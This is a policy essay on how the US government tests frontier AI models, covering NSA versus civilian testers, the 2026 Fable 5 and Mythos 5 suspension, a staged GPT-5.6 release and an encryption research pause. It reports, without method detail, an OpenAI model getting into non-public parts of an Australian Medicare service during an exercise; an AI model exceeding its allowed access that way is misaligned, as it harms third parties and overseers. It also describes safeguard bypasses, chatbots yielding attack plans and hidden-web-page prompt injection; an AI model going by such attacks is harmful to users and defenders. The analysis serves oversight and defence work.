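On September 29 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". The order's number and title appear in a note on NASA's updated explainer, Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024). CAISI became CAISSI, and the NSA's AI Security Center is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center. By the following afternoon, NIST had edited its main page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017). The renaming did not by itself change anyone's duties.

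The White House presented a voluntary accord with AI companies the same day. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with the companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

Five days later Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" that coordinates federal work on AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) listed the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office among its members. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also named Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

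None of the members named in those two reports comes from the Commerce Department, which runs the center. Trump asked the group to consult consumers, religious organizations and public interest groups, so its work extends beyond intelligence. But the group's leader oversees the NSA, and eight days after his appointment it emerged that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House. Civilian testing had lost influence over a few months, though nobody had abolished it.

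The NSA's deputy director said in late August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not name the companies taking part in the voluntary program (DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Access to all models would go well beyond the order, under which companies give the government access only to models above the threshold. The NSA's wish is understandable, since it can't be sure which models are above the threshold until it tests them.

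In December the public got a rare look at this work. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had privately told both the NSA and the center about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause their research on it, partly because it feared China would steal the results. It is unclear whether all of them paused.

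VandeHei also wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down, "like a secret regulatory regime". In response, the agency told Axios on December 8 that it "is not slowing down advances in technology" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*).

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an agency could delay one model by three weeks and still believe that it wasn't slowing technology down. The tests, the threshold and the framework are all secret, so outsiders have no good way to find out how often such delays happen. The companies briefed the center as well as the NSA, which shows that they still considered the civilian testers worth telling about an extremely sensitive discovery.

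### The case for the NSA

The NSA breaks codes and defends government networks, so it already employs people who can recognize when a model has produced a dangerous attack. Tens of thousands of military personnel, civilians and contractors work at its headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland, while the center has a few dozen staff. A tester who finds that a model can exploit a flaw in a power grid's control software has to ask someone who knows whether that software is still in use, and probably needs a security clearance to have that conversation.

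The NSA also knows what foreign attackers do. Suppose a model succeeds at a particular kind of intrusion 40% of the time. If Chinese and Russian hackers have been doing the same thing for ten years, the model adds little to their abilities, though it may help amateurs. If they have tried and failed, the 40% success rate is alarming. Public information is often not enough to tell which is the case. The agency's experience in guarding secrets is also an advantage because, as it told Axios, foreign spies are targeting the AI companies' models, research and staff.

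The other agencies in charge of designing the benchmark are weaker. CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under Trump, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), and the Treasury knows about threats to banks but lacks the expertise to lead on AI in general. The NSA avoided deep cuts, although a political purge removed some of its leaders in 2025.

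VandeHei went further, writing that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and personnel both to attack top models in tests and to handle a sudden encryption crisis. He is probably right about the encryption crisis, but the claim about testing is too strong, since the center's staff found serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI had missed. Skill at breaking codes also doesn't guarantee skill at elicitation, and the NSA has published no evaluation that would let anyone judge its testers' elicitation skills.

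Some of the NSA's advantage is money. IFP compared the $84 million it thinks the center needs each year with the price of one F-35A fighter jet. Congress could easily afford many more testers for the center, but building anything like the NSA's knowledge of foreign hackers would take years.

### The case for a civilian body

A civilian body can make its testing methods public. The center posts drafts of its methods, so anyone who finds a mistake in the current draft on uplift can tell NIST. If the NSA's benchmark has a broken task or a bad scoring rule, only people with clearances can notice, and they may be the same people who built it.

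Developers also know the center. Budd called its team "a trusted resource" for the top American companies, and OpenAI asked for it to be strengthened in the week of Trump's order. Trust matters more when participation is voluntary. A company may worry that an agency that hacks foreign networks could use its best model to do so. The worry is reasonable, because three days after the order Trump directed national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff.

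Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, noted that developers without a security clearance might not learn how their own model scored (Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*). An engineer repairing a safeguard needs to know what got past it. If she doesn't have a clearance, the NSA must either explain the problem in unclassified terms or leave her to guess.

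The center also covers more risks. A model that is mediocre at hacking but excellent at explaining how to make a toxin might never reach the NSA's threshold, but the center could catch it. Hickok added that Trump's order leaves out privacy, civil liberties and public safety.

Her main complaint was about oversight. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress, gives the Government Accountability Office no role and, in her reading, leaves no way to get the criteria or results through freedom of information requests. She also doubted that many foreign governments would trust the NSA to certify the AI they buy. That seems right, and it matters to American companies that want to sell abroad. A British or Japanese official can read the center's report on GLM-5.2 and rerun some of the tests, but cannot check the NSA's results.

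Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, drew the same conclusion. The bill would put oversight of frontier AI under civilian leadership. She told Fortune (2026) that oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

The center's recent record weakens this case. Its recent methods are public, but most of its recent findings about American models are not, and it apparently stopped publishing reports when officials told it to. Moving all testing to the center would make publication possible, but not likely.

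The government doesn't have to put all testing in one agency. The center, the NSA and CISA wrote the October guidance together, and testing could be divided in a similar way. The NSA would run the hacking tests that depend on classified knowledge, and the center would test for other risks and publish what it can. That is close to what Budd asked for. Someone would have to make sure the center still gets models early when the NSA wants them too, and the order doesn't give anyone that job.

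### An outside assessor

The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists proposal, Mingyan Liu argued that this leaves nobody outside the agency with the relevant expertise to catch its errors. If the NSA set the threshold too high because its testers gave the models poor tools, it would probably use the same tools to test a new model against that threshold and find nothing wrong.

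Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centers as assessors. These centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, are nonprofits that work for the government under long-term agreements. They have worked on AI and cybersecurity for the agencies involved, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Cleared federal officials would still make the final decision. The government already uses a similar arrangement, FedRAMP, to authorize cloud services.

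She also proposed that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. A hospital network or software company that wants early access to a covered model currently can't tell what would qualify it. This part of the proposal looks easy to adopt, because publishing the criteria would reveal nothing about the benchmark.

An extra assessor would take time and resources, which Liu considers manageable because the research centers already have contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. The money probably is manageable, but time is harder to find. If the assessor needs ten of the 30 days, the NSA's own testers lose a third of their window unless both work at once. The assessor might do better to check the benchmark and the threshold between releases and examine only a sample of individual models, since a mistake in the benchmark affects every model.

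The research centers would also be less independent than they sound. They take no money from AI companies, but the Defense Department pays them, and the NSA is part of that department. They could catch an honest mistake, but they might not insist on an unwelcome finding if their sponsor preferred to ignore it.

### Competence, independence and publicity

Competence, independence and publicity are separate properties, though people who argue about where testing belongs often treat them as one. Competence is the ability to get the right answer. Independence is freedom to report an answer that somebody powerful dislikes. Publicity means outsiders can see the answer and how the tester reached it. A hospital laboratory that tests blood is usually competent and has no stake in the result, but it shows the result only to the patient and the doctor. A company can publish a long, detailed test of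 its own product that is badly designed.

| Tester | Competence | Independence | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Strong in hacking and code-breaking; untested in public on AI models | Needs developers' cooperation; answers to the White House | Almost none |
| The center | Good record, few staff | Needs developers' cooperation; answers to the White House | Methods, and results for Chinese models |
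| Federally funded research centers | Experienced in cybersecurity | No money from developers; paid by the Defense Department | None under Liu's plan |
| Government Accountability Office | Enough to get past chatbots' safeguards | Works for Congress; needs no consent from developers | Publishes reports, without dangerous details |

The arguments for the NSA are mostly about competence, while Hickok's and Trahan's are mostly about openness, so they can all be right. Liu's remedy would add some independence and a second check on competence, but the results would remain just as secret.

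Independence gets the least attention, although neither main candidate has much of it. Officials apparently silenced the center with an instruction, and a purge removed NSA leaders. A tester at either agency would have reason to be nervous after finding a serious flaw in a model the president had just praised. Moving the work from one agency to the other would not change that. The Brennan Center pointed out that only Congress can establish and fund an independent testing authority, and a law could also protect the director from dismissal or require regular reports. Independence from developers is a separate problem, since both agencies still depend on companies that can refuse to take part.

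The government can publish part of what it learns from testing, which reduces the conflict with secrecy. It has already published how often named American models built working browser exploits, without releasing the exploits themselves. For a covered frontier model, the NSA could likewise announce after release which kinds of task it tested, how many attempts it allowed, whether the safeguards were on and whether an outside assessor agreed with the result. It could give Congress the scores in a classified annex. Such a notice would be quite useful to a hospital deciding how quickly to patch its systems, and it would give an attacker very little information.

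## From a test result to a government decision

Between June and December 2026, federal officials intervened at least three times in what American companies did with their most capable models. They forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to limit the release of another. According to anonymous accounts, they also asked three companies to pause research that might help break encryption. Neither the center nor the NSA has published a test that would explain any of these decisions.

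### Ability to test and power to act

A government can have technical capacity, authority, both or neither.

| | Power over the developer | No power over the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Able to test | The Commerce Department in late June 2026 | The center in ordinary times |
| Unable to test | A licensing office without testers; Commerce acted much like one on June 12, 2026 | Most of the world's governments |

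The center can find flaws in a company's model but normally cannot make the company fix them. In 2025, it and the UK institute found ways around Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic chose to fix the weaknesses, though the center could not have forced it to. The company wrote in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that the testers' work had "materially improved the security of our systems".

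Most governments have no team that can test a frontier model and no leverage over the American companies that build them. When their citizens lost access to Anthropic's newest models overnight in June, these governments could not check the reason or appeal.

The other two combinations both occurred at the Commerce Department within a single month. Commerce houses the center and enforces export controls, so Secretary Howard Lutnick oversaw both the testers and the legal power. He used that power on June 12, with no public sign that he had asked the testers first. By June 30 the center had tested the model's safeguards, although only Anthropic has described the result.

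### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards that passed questions on some topics to an older model. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

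Three days later both were offline. Anthropic gave its account in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and, at the end of the month, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Most of what is known about the last 24 hours before the shutdown comes from unnamed people quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

| Date and time | Event | Who says so |
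|---|---|---|
| Before June 9 | Anthropic tells the government several times about the planned release, and nobody objects | Source close to Anthropic |
| June 11, evening | Amazon calls officials about a way around Fable's safeguards; at least five other companies call that night or the next morning | Anonymous sources |
| June 12, early | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model | Anonymous official |
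| June 12, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | Source at Anthropic |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the directive | Anthropic |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable | Axios |
| June 26 | Lutnick allows Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" | Letter seen by Bloomberg |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls | Anthropic and Lutnick |
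| July 1 | Fable returns worldwide | Anthropic |

Anthropic later confirmed that the report came from Amazon, a major investor in the company. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* cites a Wall Street Journal account that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that Trump approved the decision soon after.

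#### Export controls as the tool

Export controls normally stop companies from sending weapons, advanced chips or sensitive know-how abroad. Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a license, which officials would consider case by case, before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world. He cited a law on civilian technology that a rival's military could use for intelligence, according to a summary of the letter in 凤凰网科技's *美商务部长警告信曝光* (2026). He threatened Anthropic with criminal charges if it disobeyed, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). Lutnick warned that foreign military intelligence might use the models or obtain them indirectly (Freifeld, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026), but Anthropic said he gave no details.

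The controls also covered "deemed exports", or giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. Anthropic's foreign employees therefore lost access. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone.

CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) described this as the first time officials had used such powers to restrict an AI model. Trump had signed his order on voluntary testing ten days earlier. Its clause against mandatory licensing covers the order's own testing provisions and did not stop Lutnick from using an older power.

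The directive was poorly suited to the problem. If a way around Fable's safeguards really did give the public a dangerous hacking tool, American criminals could use it just as foreign ones could, yet the directive still allowed Anthropic to serve Americans. It led to a full recall only because the company couldn't tell American users from foreign ones.

#### How serious the weakness was

Anthropic called the weakness narrow. It tested less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that many could match Fable's findings in Amazon's report. Every model it tried, including the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the most alarming item, one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw.

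David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, gave the administration's side on X the next day. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) quotes him as saying that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks argued that any bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious. That is true, but his argument assumes that this bypass unlocked the abilities that made Mythos dangerous. Anthropic denied that it did, and testers could have determined who was right.

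Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. Anthropic gave her the report, but the judgment was her own. The government has not published any evidence to justify its response.

Semafor reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had not raised this when they discussed the Fable bypass. If officials did have this suspicion, it would explain why they chose export controls, but a test of Fable's safeguards would have had little bearing on whether the suspicion was correct.

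Sacks's complaint has some merit. Anthropic had spent two months warning that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, so officials had reason to be nervous about any weakness in the safeguards between it and the public. The company was also able to fix the weakness. Within about two weeks it had trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupts more harmless coding work.

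#### What the testers did before and after

Anthropic said that before Fable's release, the US government, the UK institute, private organizations and its own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. It did not say which US agency took part or how many of those hours were the government's. The center is the most likely candidate, given its agreement with the company.

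The British tests produced the most relevant known result. According to CNAS, Anthropic wrote in Fable's model card that the UK institute had found a way past the safeguards for single exchanges within hours and had extended it to longer tasks within days. Anthropic maintained that no tester had found a universal bypass, one that works across a wide range of dangerous requests. But readers of the model card knew before June 11 that people could get around some of Fable's safeguards. The useful question was whether Amazon's method gave attackers anything they couldn't get elsewhere.

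The NSA's role is harder to establish. The agency was still designing the classified benchmark that Trump had ordered, which was not due until August. According to a June Nextgov headline shown alongside Kelley and DiMolfetta's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026), parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5 amid the Pentagon's supply chain dispute with Anthropic. The agency had therefore been using the model, but no public account mentions an NSA test behind the directive.

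After the directive, the center's researchers tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic wrote that the researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, it counts against the directive, because it includes the safeguards that were in place on June 12. The center has not published its own account. It is the civilian team best placed to settle the argument in public, but officials had told it to stop publishing, according to news reports that came out the same week as the Fable release.

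#### What a test could have changed

Testers who received Amazon's report on the evening of June 11 would have had to reproduce the method, give the same tasks to other public models, and then try to extend the method to more dangerous tasks.

A few skilled people could probably finish the first two in a day. Anthropic's results suggest they would have found that weaker models could already give Fable's answers. The third takes longer, as the British work on Fable showed, and until it was done, nobody could rule out a bigger hole. So a test would not necessarily have justified Lutnick in doing nothing. It would have supported something like a pause of a few days while testers looked for a way to extend the method, instead of open-ended controls that lasted 18 days.

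He might have gone ahead anyway. An unnamed source who knew the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the episode by fixing the problem or pausing access. In Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a senior official also blamed the company's attitude. If officials acted mainly because they no longer trusted Anthropic, a reassuring test result from the center might not have persuaded them, though it would at least have made the decision harder to defend.

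CNAS wants the center and the NSA to run a standing process for such reports. They would reproduce each bypass, try it on models across the industry, and judge how widely it works, how long it holds up in extended tasks, how dangerous the results are and how many people could obtain the bypass. Anthropic is drafting a similar scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but its first criterion is how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, which is the comparison that mattered most for Fable. A company shouldn't be the only one to score a weakness in its own product, so the government would also need people who can score it.

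#### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on the Monday after the shutdown, and cofounder Tom Brown later joined the talks. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that the company's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" and allowed selected partners to use Mythos 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that these partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The more dangerous version therefore returned first, to users officials had approved.

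Commerce lifted the rest of the controls on June 30. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reported that it did so after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. The company promised the following:

- early government access to models that push the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards
- Anthropic staff to work beside the government's evaluators
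- quick notice of significant bypasses and patterns of misuse
- "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research

These are valuable to a center that spends most of its small budget on staff. But free computing from a company whose models the center tests also makes the center more dependent on that company. And because the promises came with the new filter, nobody outside the talks can tell how much the center's tests contributed to the decision. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that it was unclear what Anthropic had needed to do to satisfy the government.

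### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

On the day Lutnick partly cleared Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that it would first offer its new model, GPT-5.6, as a preview to partners approved by the US government. It planned a wider release in the following weeks. OpenAI said it was acting at the administration's request, though nobody cited a law. This intervention was therefore on the record from the start, unlike much of the Fable story.

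The reason for the request is unknown. Two weeks earlier, an administration official had told Axios that no other company's model surpassed the bar Mythos had set, so officials did not regard those models as national security threats. Either GPT-5.6 had surpassed that bar or officials had become more cautious after Fable. A capability test could distinguish between these explanations, and the center's agreement with OpenAI allowed it to run one. If it did, neither the center nor OpenAI has mentioned the result.

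The British institute later found that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't solve Zero Energy. The model might still have been very good at other kinds of attack, so this finding doesn't prove that it was harmless. But it shows that a government tester can publish evidence relevant to such a request without revealing anything sensitive.

A staged release is a much milder step than a recall. It gives defenders time to patch their systems, and OpenAI's customers had not yet built anything on the new model. Even if a test had shown that GPT-5.6 was only slightly better than GPT-5.5, a few weeks' delay would have done limited harm. The larger problem is that outsiders can't tell what would lead officials to make the same request again.

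### The pause in encryption research

The companies have confirmed part of the story behind the encryption pause. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at both firms, working separately and "while testing unreleased models", had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They promptly reported these to the government. The weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

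The NSA urged organizations on December 2 to adopt those standards faster, and eight large technology companies supported this the same day in OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to the standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned.

They did not mention a pause, but two anonymous sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused such research at the NSA's request. According to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carried the Reuters report, Google's work nearly stopped in November, and one of the sources said Anthropic paused in October.

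OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came close to confirming it when he said on a podcast that who sees what, and when, was a decision "the government correctly has decided they get to make". But in their joint statement, the two companies seemed to object politely, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries.

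In this case testing clearly did inform the government, but the companies did the testing. Government experts still had to judge whether the mathematical weakness was real and how close anyone was to a working attack. Cryptographers can check the first on paper, but the second is harder to judge because it depends on what the model can do with a great deal of computing power. An attack that costs $10 million is a very different problem from one that costs $100 billion. To make its own estimate, the government would need to run the unreleased models or watch the companies run them. The NSA is probably the best-qualified agency to do this, but whether it did is not public.

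Another test could have influenced the length of the pause. A pause is useful only as long as China's developers can't make the same discoveries. One of the Reuters sources said that it had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. Those estimates cover models in general, but the center already downloads and tests the best open Chinese models, so it could measure how good they are at this kind of mathematics. If they were nearly as good, a long pause would mainly delay American defenders.

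The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It protects the US government's codes and breaks those of other countries, so it may gain from keeping a weakness secret. Its public warning on December 2 suggests that it put defense first in this case, although it had little choice because the companies knew about the weaknesses.

The same two sources said the agency is considering going further by requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies and asking for a first look at any significant findings. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them. Some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own research. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, expects the effort to fail because foreign companies would carry on, and told Reuters there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". He is probably right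 over a period of years, but a delay of several months could still help if organizations used it to replace their encryption.

### Models that officials reportedly turned back

VandeHei wrote that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He named no models and cited no source. He may have meant only Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, or there may have been other cases that never became public.

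The uncertainty matters because this is where in-house testing is most likely to have played a part. The system worked roughly as its designers intended if the NSA examined an unreleased model under the new framework, found it too capable and persuaded the developer to hold it back, but not if an official simply disliked a company's plans. Outsiders can't tell which happened. The government could remove much of the doubt by publishing each year how many models it had asked developers to delay, and in how many of those cases its own testers had recommended the delay.

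### Whether voluntary testing is voluntary

On paper, developers can decline the testing in Trump's order, but the events of June gave them reason to doubt that they could do so in practice. Anthropic refused a request to withdraw Fable and within hours received a letter threatening criminal charges. When OpenAI received a request two weeks later, it complied. A person familiar with the directive described it to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime," and an administration official said that any model at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration.

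Some officials evidently thought so from the beginning. They accused Anthropic of ignoring the order by releasing Fable before the government had set up its clearinghouse, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. The complaint is weak because Trump had described the clearinghouse as a place to coordinate software patches, not to approve models, and the White House announced it only in mid-July, as Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported. The order did not require Anthropic to get permission, and waiting for the clearinghouse would have delayed the release by more than a month.

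One forced withdrawal doesn't prove that every company faces the same pressure. Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon, and Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), couldn't tell whether the directive was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about national security. Sacks denied that the directive had any link to the dispute. A company on better terms with the White House might be able to refuse with milder consequences, but it would still take a considerable risk, especially shortly before a public share sale like the one Anthropic was planning.

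Cooperation didn't protect Anthropic, which is the more awkward lesson for the center. The company had given the government notice and, by its own account, let officials test the safeguards, but it still lost its main product. A sensible developer would conclude that it needs explicit approval from somebody senior, not just testing. That turns voluntary testing into an informal license, with the drawbacks of a real one but without the published criteria, deadlines or right of appeal that usually come with it.

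Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases. In a June statement, reprinted in *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (Davison, 2026), it asked for a process set out in law. Large developers can afford such a process more easily than small ones, so the request is partly in Anthropic's own interest.

### What the bills in Congress would change

The bill to write the center into law, which a House committee approved in June, would stop a future commerce secretary from abolishing it by memo and make it easier for Congress to demand regular reports. But writing the center into law would not by itself oblige developers to do anything, and the center would still be unable to act on its test results.

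The Great American AI Act would use licensed private auditors, and the FRONTIER Act a civilian overseer. Either bill could move decisions like those made in June into a more public process, depending on what Congress let the auditors or overseer do with a bad result.

A law that only made testing mandatory would have changed little for Fable, since government testers had already examined it. Officials lacked a rule about what evidence justifies a recall, who has to produce it and how soon. For example, a law could let the commerce secretary suspend a model for 72 hours while the center or the NSA tried to reproduce the reported weakness. To extend the suspension, the secretary would have to give the developer the test result, classified if necessary, and the developer could challenge it in court. The government could still act quickly on a night like June 11, and the need for that speed is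 the best argument for its broad export powers.

It would also require testers who can do the work in three days. With a few dozen staff, the center could probably handle one such case at a time, but might struggle if two companies' models had problems in the same week.

In early December the administration was still relying on the companies' promises. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called on them to act responsibly over encryption, citing what "they committed in the historic White House Accord", the voluntary agreement of September (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay 2026, *The world is not ending*).

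## What testing capacity is worth if China is a rival and if it is a partner

Many arguments about American AI testing are really about China, though the people making them seldom state their assumptions. Most assume that China is either a rival or a partner.

In the rival case, China's leaders want to lead in AI more than they fear what it might do. They join safety talks to slow American companies down, learn what the Americans know or get export controls relaxed. They would break an agreement whenever they thought they could gain by breaking it and not get caught. In the partner case, they believe advanced AI could cause a catastrophe that would hurt China too, and they would keep an agreement to prevent one as long as the United States did. They would be partners only in preventing that catastrophe, and might go on stealing trade secrets.

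American politicians mostly talk as if China were a rival. *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), an article that Senator Jim Banks's office posted, attributes the superhero line to Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Two days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead.

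Steven Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology, who took part in unofficial talks in Shanghai and Beijing, is closer to the partner view. He argued in *Ahead of Beijing* that there are some risks neither country can manage alone, and that common cause on them "is not a concession". Mark Beall (2025) told a House committee that America is in two races, one against China for commercial dominance and one of "humanity against time and our own creation". On his view, China could be a rival in the first race and still have good reason to cooperate in the second.

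President Xi Jinping told Trump in September that the two countries compete over AI but can cooperate even more, and should not put up defenses against each other, according to Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026). A clever rival would say the same thing as a sincere partner, so Chinese statements like this don't settle which one China is.

### Where the official talks stand

The two governments held one dialogue on AI, in May 2024, and then no more for two years. A veteran of the Biden administration recalled in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing first gave the idea "a cold shoulder", partly because it resented American export controls, but agreed after seeing that the world expected leadership from both countries and that talking had little downside.

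Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart talks on AI, according to Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). Bessent announced a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. He also thought Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because America was ahead in AI (Lawder (2026), *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

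The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, the White House summit gave the dialogue a formal name and added a channel for the two governments to warn each other about serious incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' announcements. The only real difference is in the dialogue's name, where Washington uses "Super Intelligence" and Beijing uses "AI".

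In a November speech, Bessent said he expected the two sides "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reported this to Chinese readers, but China's official summary of the dialogue did not list testing among its subjects.

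Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans must take part in any major military decision involving AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), reports that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. Neither account reports any exchange on testing. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

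Meanwhile, the two governments kept competing. DigiChina's *Forum* described tit-for-tat cybersecurity measures that the two had taken against each other's frontier models by July. Shortly before a Chinese internet conference in early November, Washington ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, which Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) noted with some displeasure. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips.

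The US and Chinese governments now talk about a few shared dangers and compete over nearly everything else. This mixed case is compatible with either view of Chinese motives.

### Benefits that don't depend on China

American models would have accidents even if China had no AI industry. During an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. The company disclosed this and found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A government with its own testers can try to reproduce such an incident and check whether the next version does it again, instead of having only the company's assurance.

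Criminals and terrorists don't need China's help to misuse American models. The Government Accountability Office got usable attack plans out of four American chatbots, and the people most likely to try the same thing are American subscribers. That risk alone justifies safeguard tests and uplift studies.

The government also depends on these models. If a federal agency uses one to review its software, and the model consistently misses a certain kind of flaw, every system it has reviewed may have that flaw. The developer may never notice, because it doesn't see the agency's code. Someone in government has to be able to test the model on that work before thousands of employees rely on it.

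Chinese officials have discovered the same problems without American prompting. After the AI agent OpenClaw spread through China in early 2026, the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that instructions hidden in web pages could make it leak data. The American institute had studied the same weakness with Claude a year earlier. The Ministry of State Security followed the warning with a guide called the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", as *AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI's newsletter, reported.

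So testing capacity is valuable whatever one's opinion of Xi. China's aims determine how much more it is worth and which parts matter most.

### If China is a rival

#### Knowing what a stolen model would give away

Senator Ted Budd argued in a letter that the NSA and the center should work together, writing that "we can't ignore the risk of exfiltration of technology by our adversaries". Exfiltration here would mean copying a model's trained parameters from a company's computers. To know what the thief gained, officials need to test the model's capabilities with its safeguards off, using as much money and time as an intelligence service would.

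Estimating what China would gain by stealing an American model also requires subtracting what Chinese models can already do. The best Chinese models nearly match American ones on school mathematics, so a stolen model would add almost nothing there. But the Chinese model Kimi K3 failed completely at building working browser exploits, so China would gain nearly all of the leading American models' ability at that task.

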